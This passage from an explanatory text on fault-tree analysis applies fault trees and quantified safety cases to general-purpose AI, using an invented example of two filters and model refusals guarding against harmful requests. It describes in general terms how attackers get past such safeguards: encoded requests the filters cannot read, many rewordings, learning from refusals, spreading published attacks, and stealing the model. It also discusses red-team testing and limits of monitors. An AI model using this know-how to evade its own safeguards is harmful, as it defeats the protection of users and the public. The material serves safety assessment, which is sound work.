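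The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, and most would have no data. The overall estimate omits any situation that nobody listed, such as the first snow.

Herd and colleagues apply the method to one component and leave combinations of components to later work. Their separate estimates for each situation are the inputs that the shared-cause formula from the section on dependence requires for an AND gate, provided that both components use the same list of situations. For the fog row, the analyst would have to use a limit of 0.91, so the first detector would barely lower the combined failure limit below that of the second detector alone.

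### Fault trees for general-purpose AI

In all of these analyses, the network has one narrow task and operates in conditions that engineers can describe. A general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, has neither a narrow task nor such conditions. Developers could still use a fault tree as part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Herd and colleagues note that industrial safety cases rarely have complete statistical evidence for a whole system. These cases usually combine numbers for some components with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

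In an invented example, a company wants to prevent users from obtaining instructions for a dangerous attack. A filter screens each request, the model should refuse harmful requests, and a second filter screens the answers. The top event requires all three to fail. In tests on harmful requests, the first filter misses 2%, the model complies with 5% and the second filter misses 3%. If these failures are independent, a harmful request succeeds with probability 3 × 10⁻⁵.

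#### What the tree makes visible

The tree requires the company to state the independence assumption, so a reviewer can question it. Without the assumption, the probability could be as high as 0.02. If 1% of harmful requests arrive in a code that neither filter can read, and the model complies with half of them, these requests alone give a success probability of 0.005, about 170 times the first result. This could happen without changing any of the three test results.

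A fault tree can also show that a developer is working on the wrong part. If someone steals the model and runs it without filters, none of the three safeguards matters. The theft is a minimal cut set with one member, and improving the filters doesn't reduce its probability. That probability would have to come from expert judgement, because no company can sample hundreds of attempted thefts. The company would also have to express both branches in the same unit, since the filters fail per request and a theft probability is more naturally stated per year.

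#### Unclear components and determined attackers

The components of the tree are less distinct than a camera and a lidar. The filters may be language models trained on similar data, and the model's ability to refuse comes from the same network as its ability to help. Engineers can draw these functions as separate boxes, but they have no physical reason to expect them to fail independently. Cima and colleagues raise a related objection to safety monitors in aircraft. They argue that recognising an unsafe situation can be as hard as the original task, so the monitor may need to be as complex as the system it watches.

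The more serious difficulty is that attackers choose their requests. A failure rate measured on a fixed set of harmful requests applies to requests of that kind. Someone who tries 10,000 different wordings, each with an independent success probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵, succeeds at least once with probability 0.26. A skilled attacker does better by learning from each refusal. A conformal threshold has the same weakness, since attackers look for inputs that the calibration set did not contain. The total variation distance between the calibration and operating distributions may then be close to 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

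The failure rate also changes over time. An attack may stay unknown for months, but once somebody publishes it, thousands of people can use it the same day. Their successes share one cause, so the average failure rate from earlier months is a poor guide to the next day's. The company will probably then change a filter or update the model, which makes its old test results obsolete.

#### Sampling attackers instead of requests

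Developers can avoid part of this problem by treating an attacker's whole campaign as one trial. For example, a company might recruit 300 testers and give each a week to break the safeguards. If none succeeds and the testers work independently, the 95% upper limit on the success probability is 0.0099 per attacker. This is a sample-based bound for a basic event, and it includes everything an attacker can learn in a week.

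The bound applies to attackers with the same skill, time and tools as the testers, and to the version of the system that the testers attacked. If 1,000 such people try, the bound allows up to about ten successes on average. If they share their methods, one success may lead to many more. The bound does not cover an attacker who has a year instead of a week.

#### Doubt about the argument itself

A quantified safety case also needs a probability that its argument is wrong. Suppose the company is 95% confident that a system fails with probability at most 0.001 per use. If nothing is known about the remaining 5%, the system might fail every time in that case. The probability that the next use fails could then be as high as

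0.95 · 0.001 + 0.05 = 0.051.

The company could claim a failure probability near 0.001 without further evidence only if its doubt about the argument were well below 0.001. Doubts about the argument's separate claims add up, like the error probabilities of several confidence limits. For a general-purpose model, some of these claims concern how attackers will behave, and more test requests do little to strengthen those claims.
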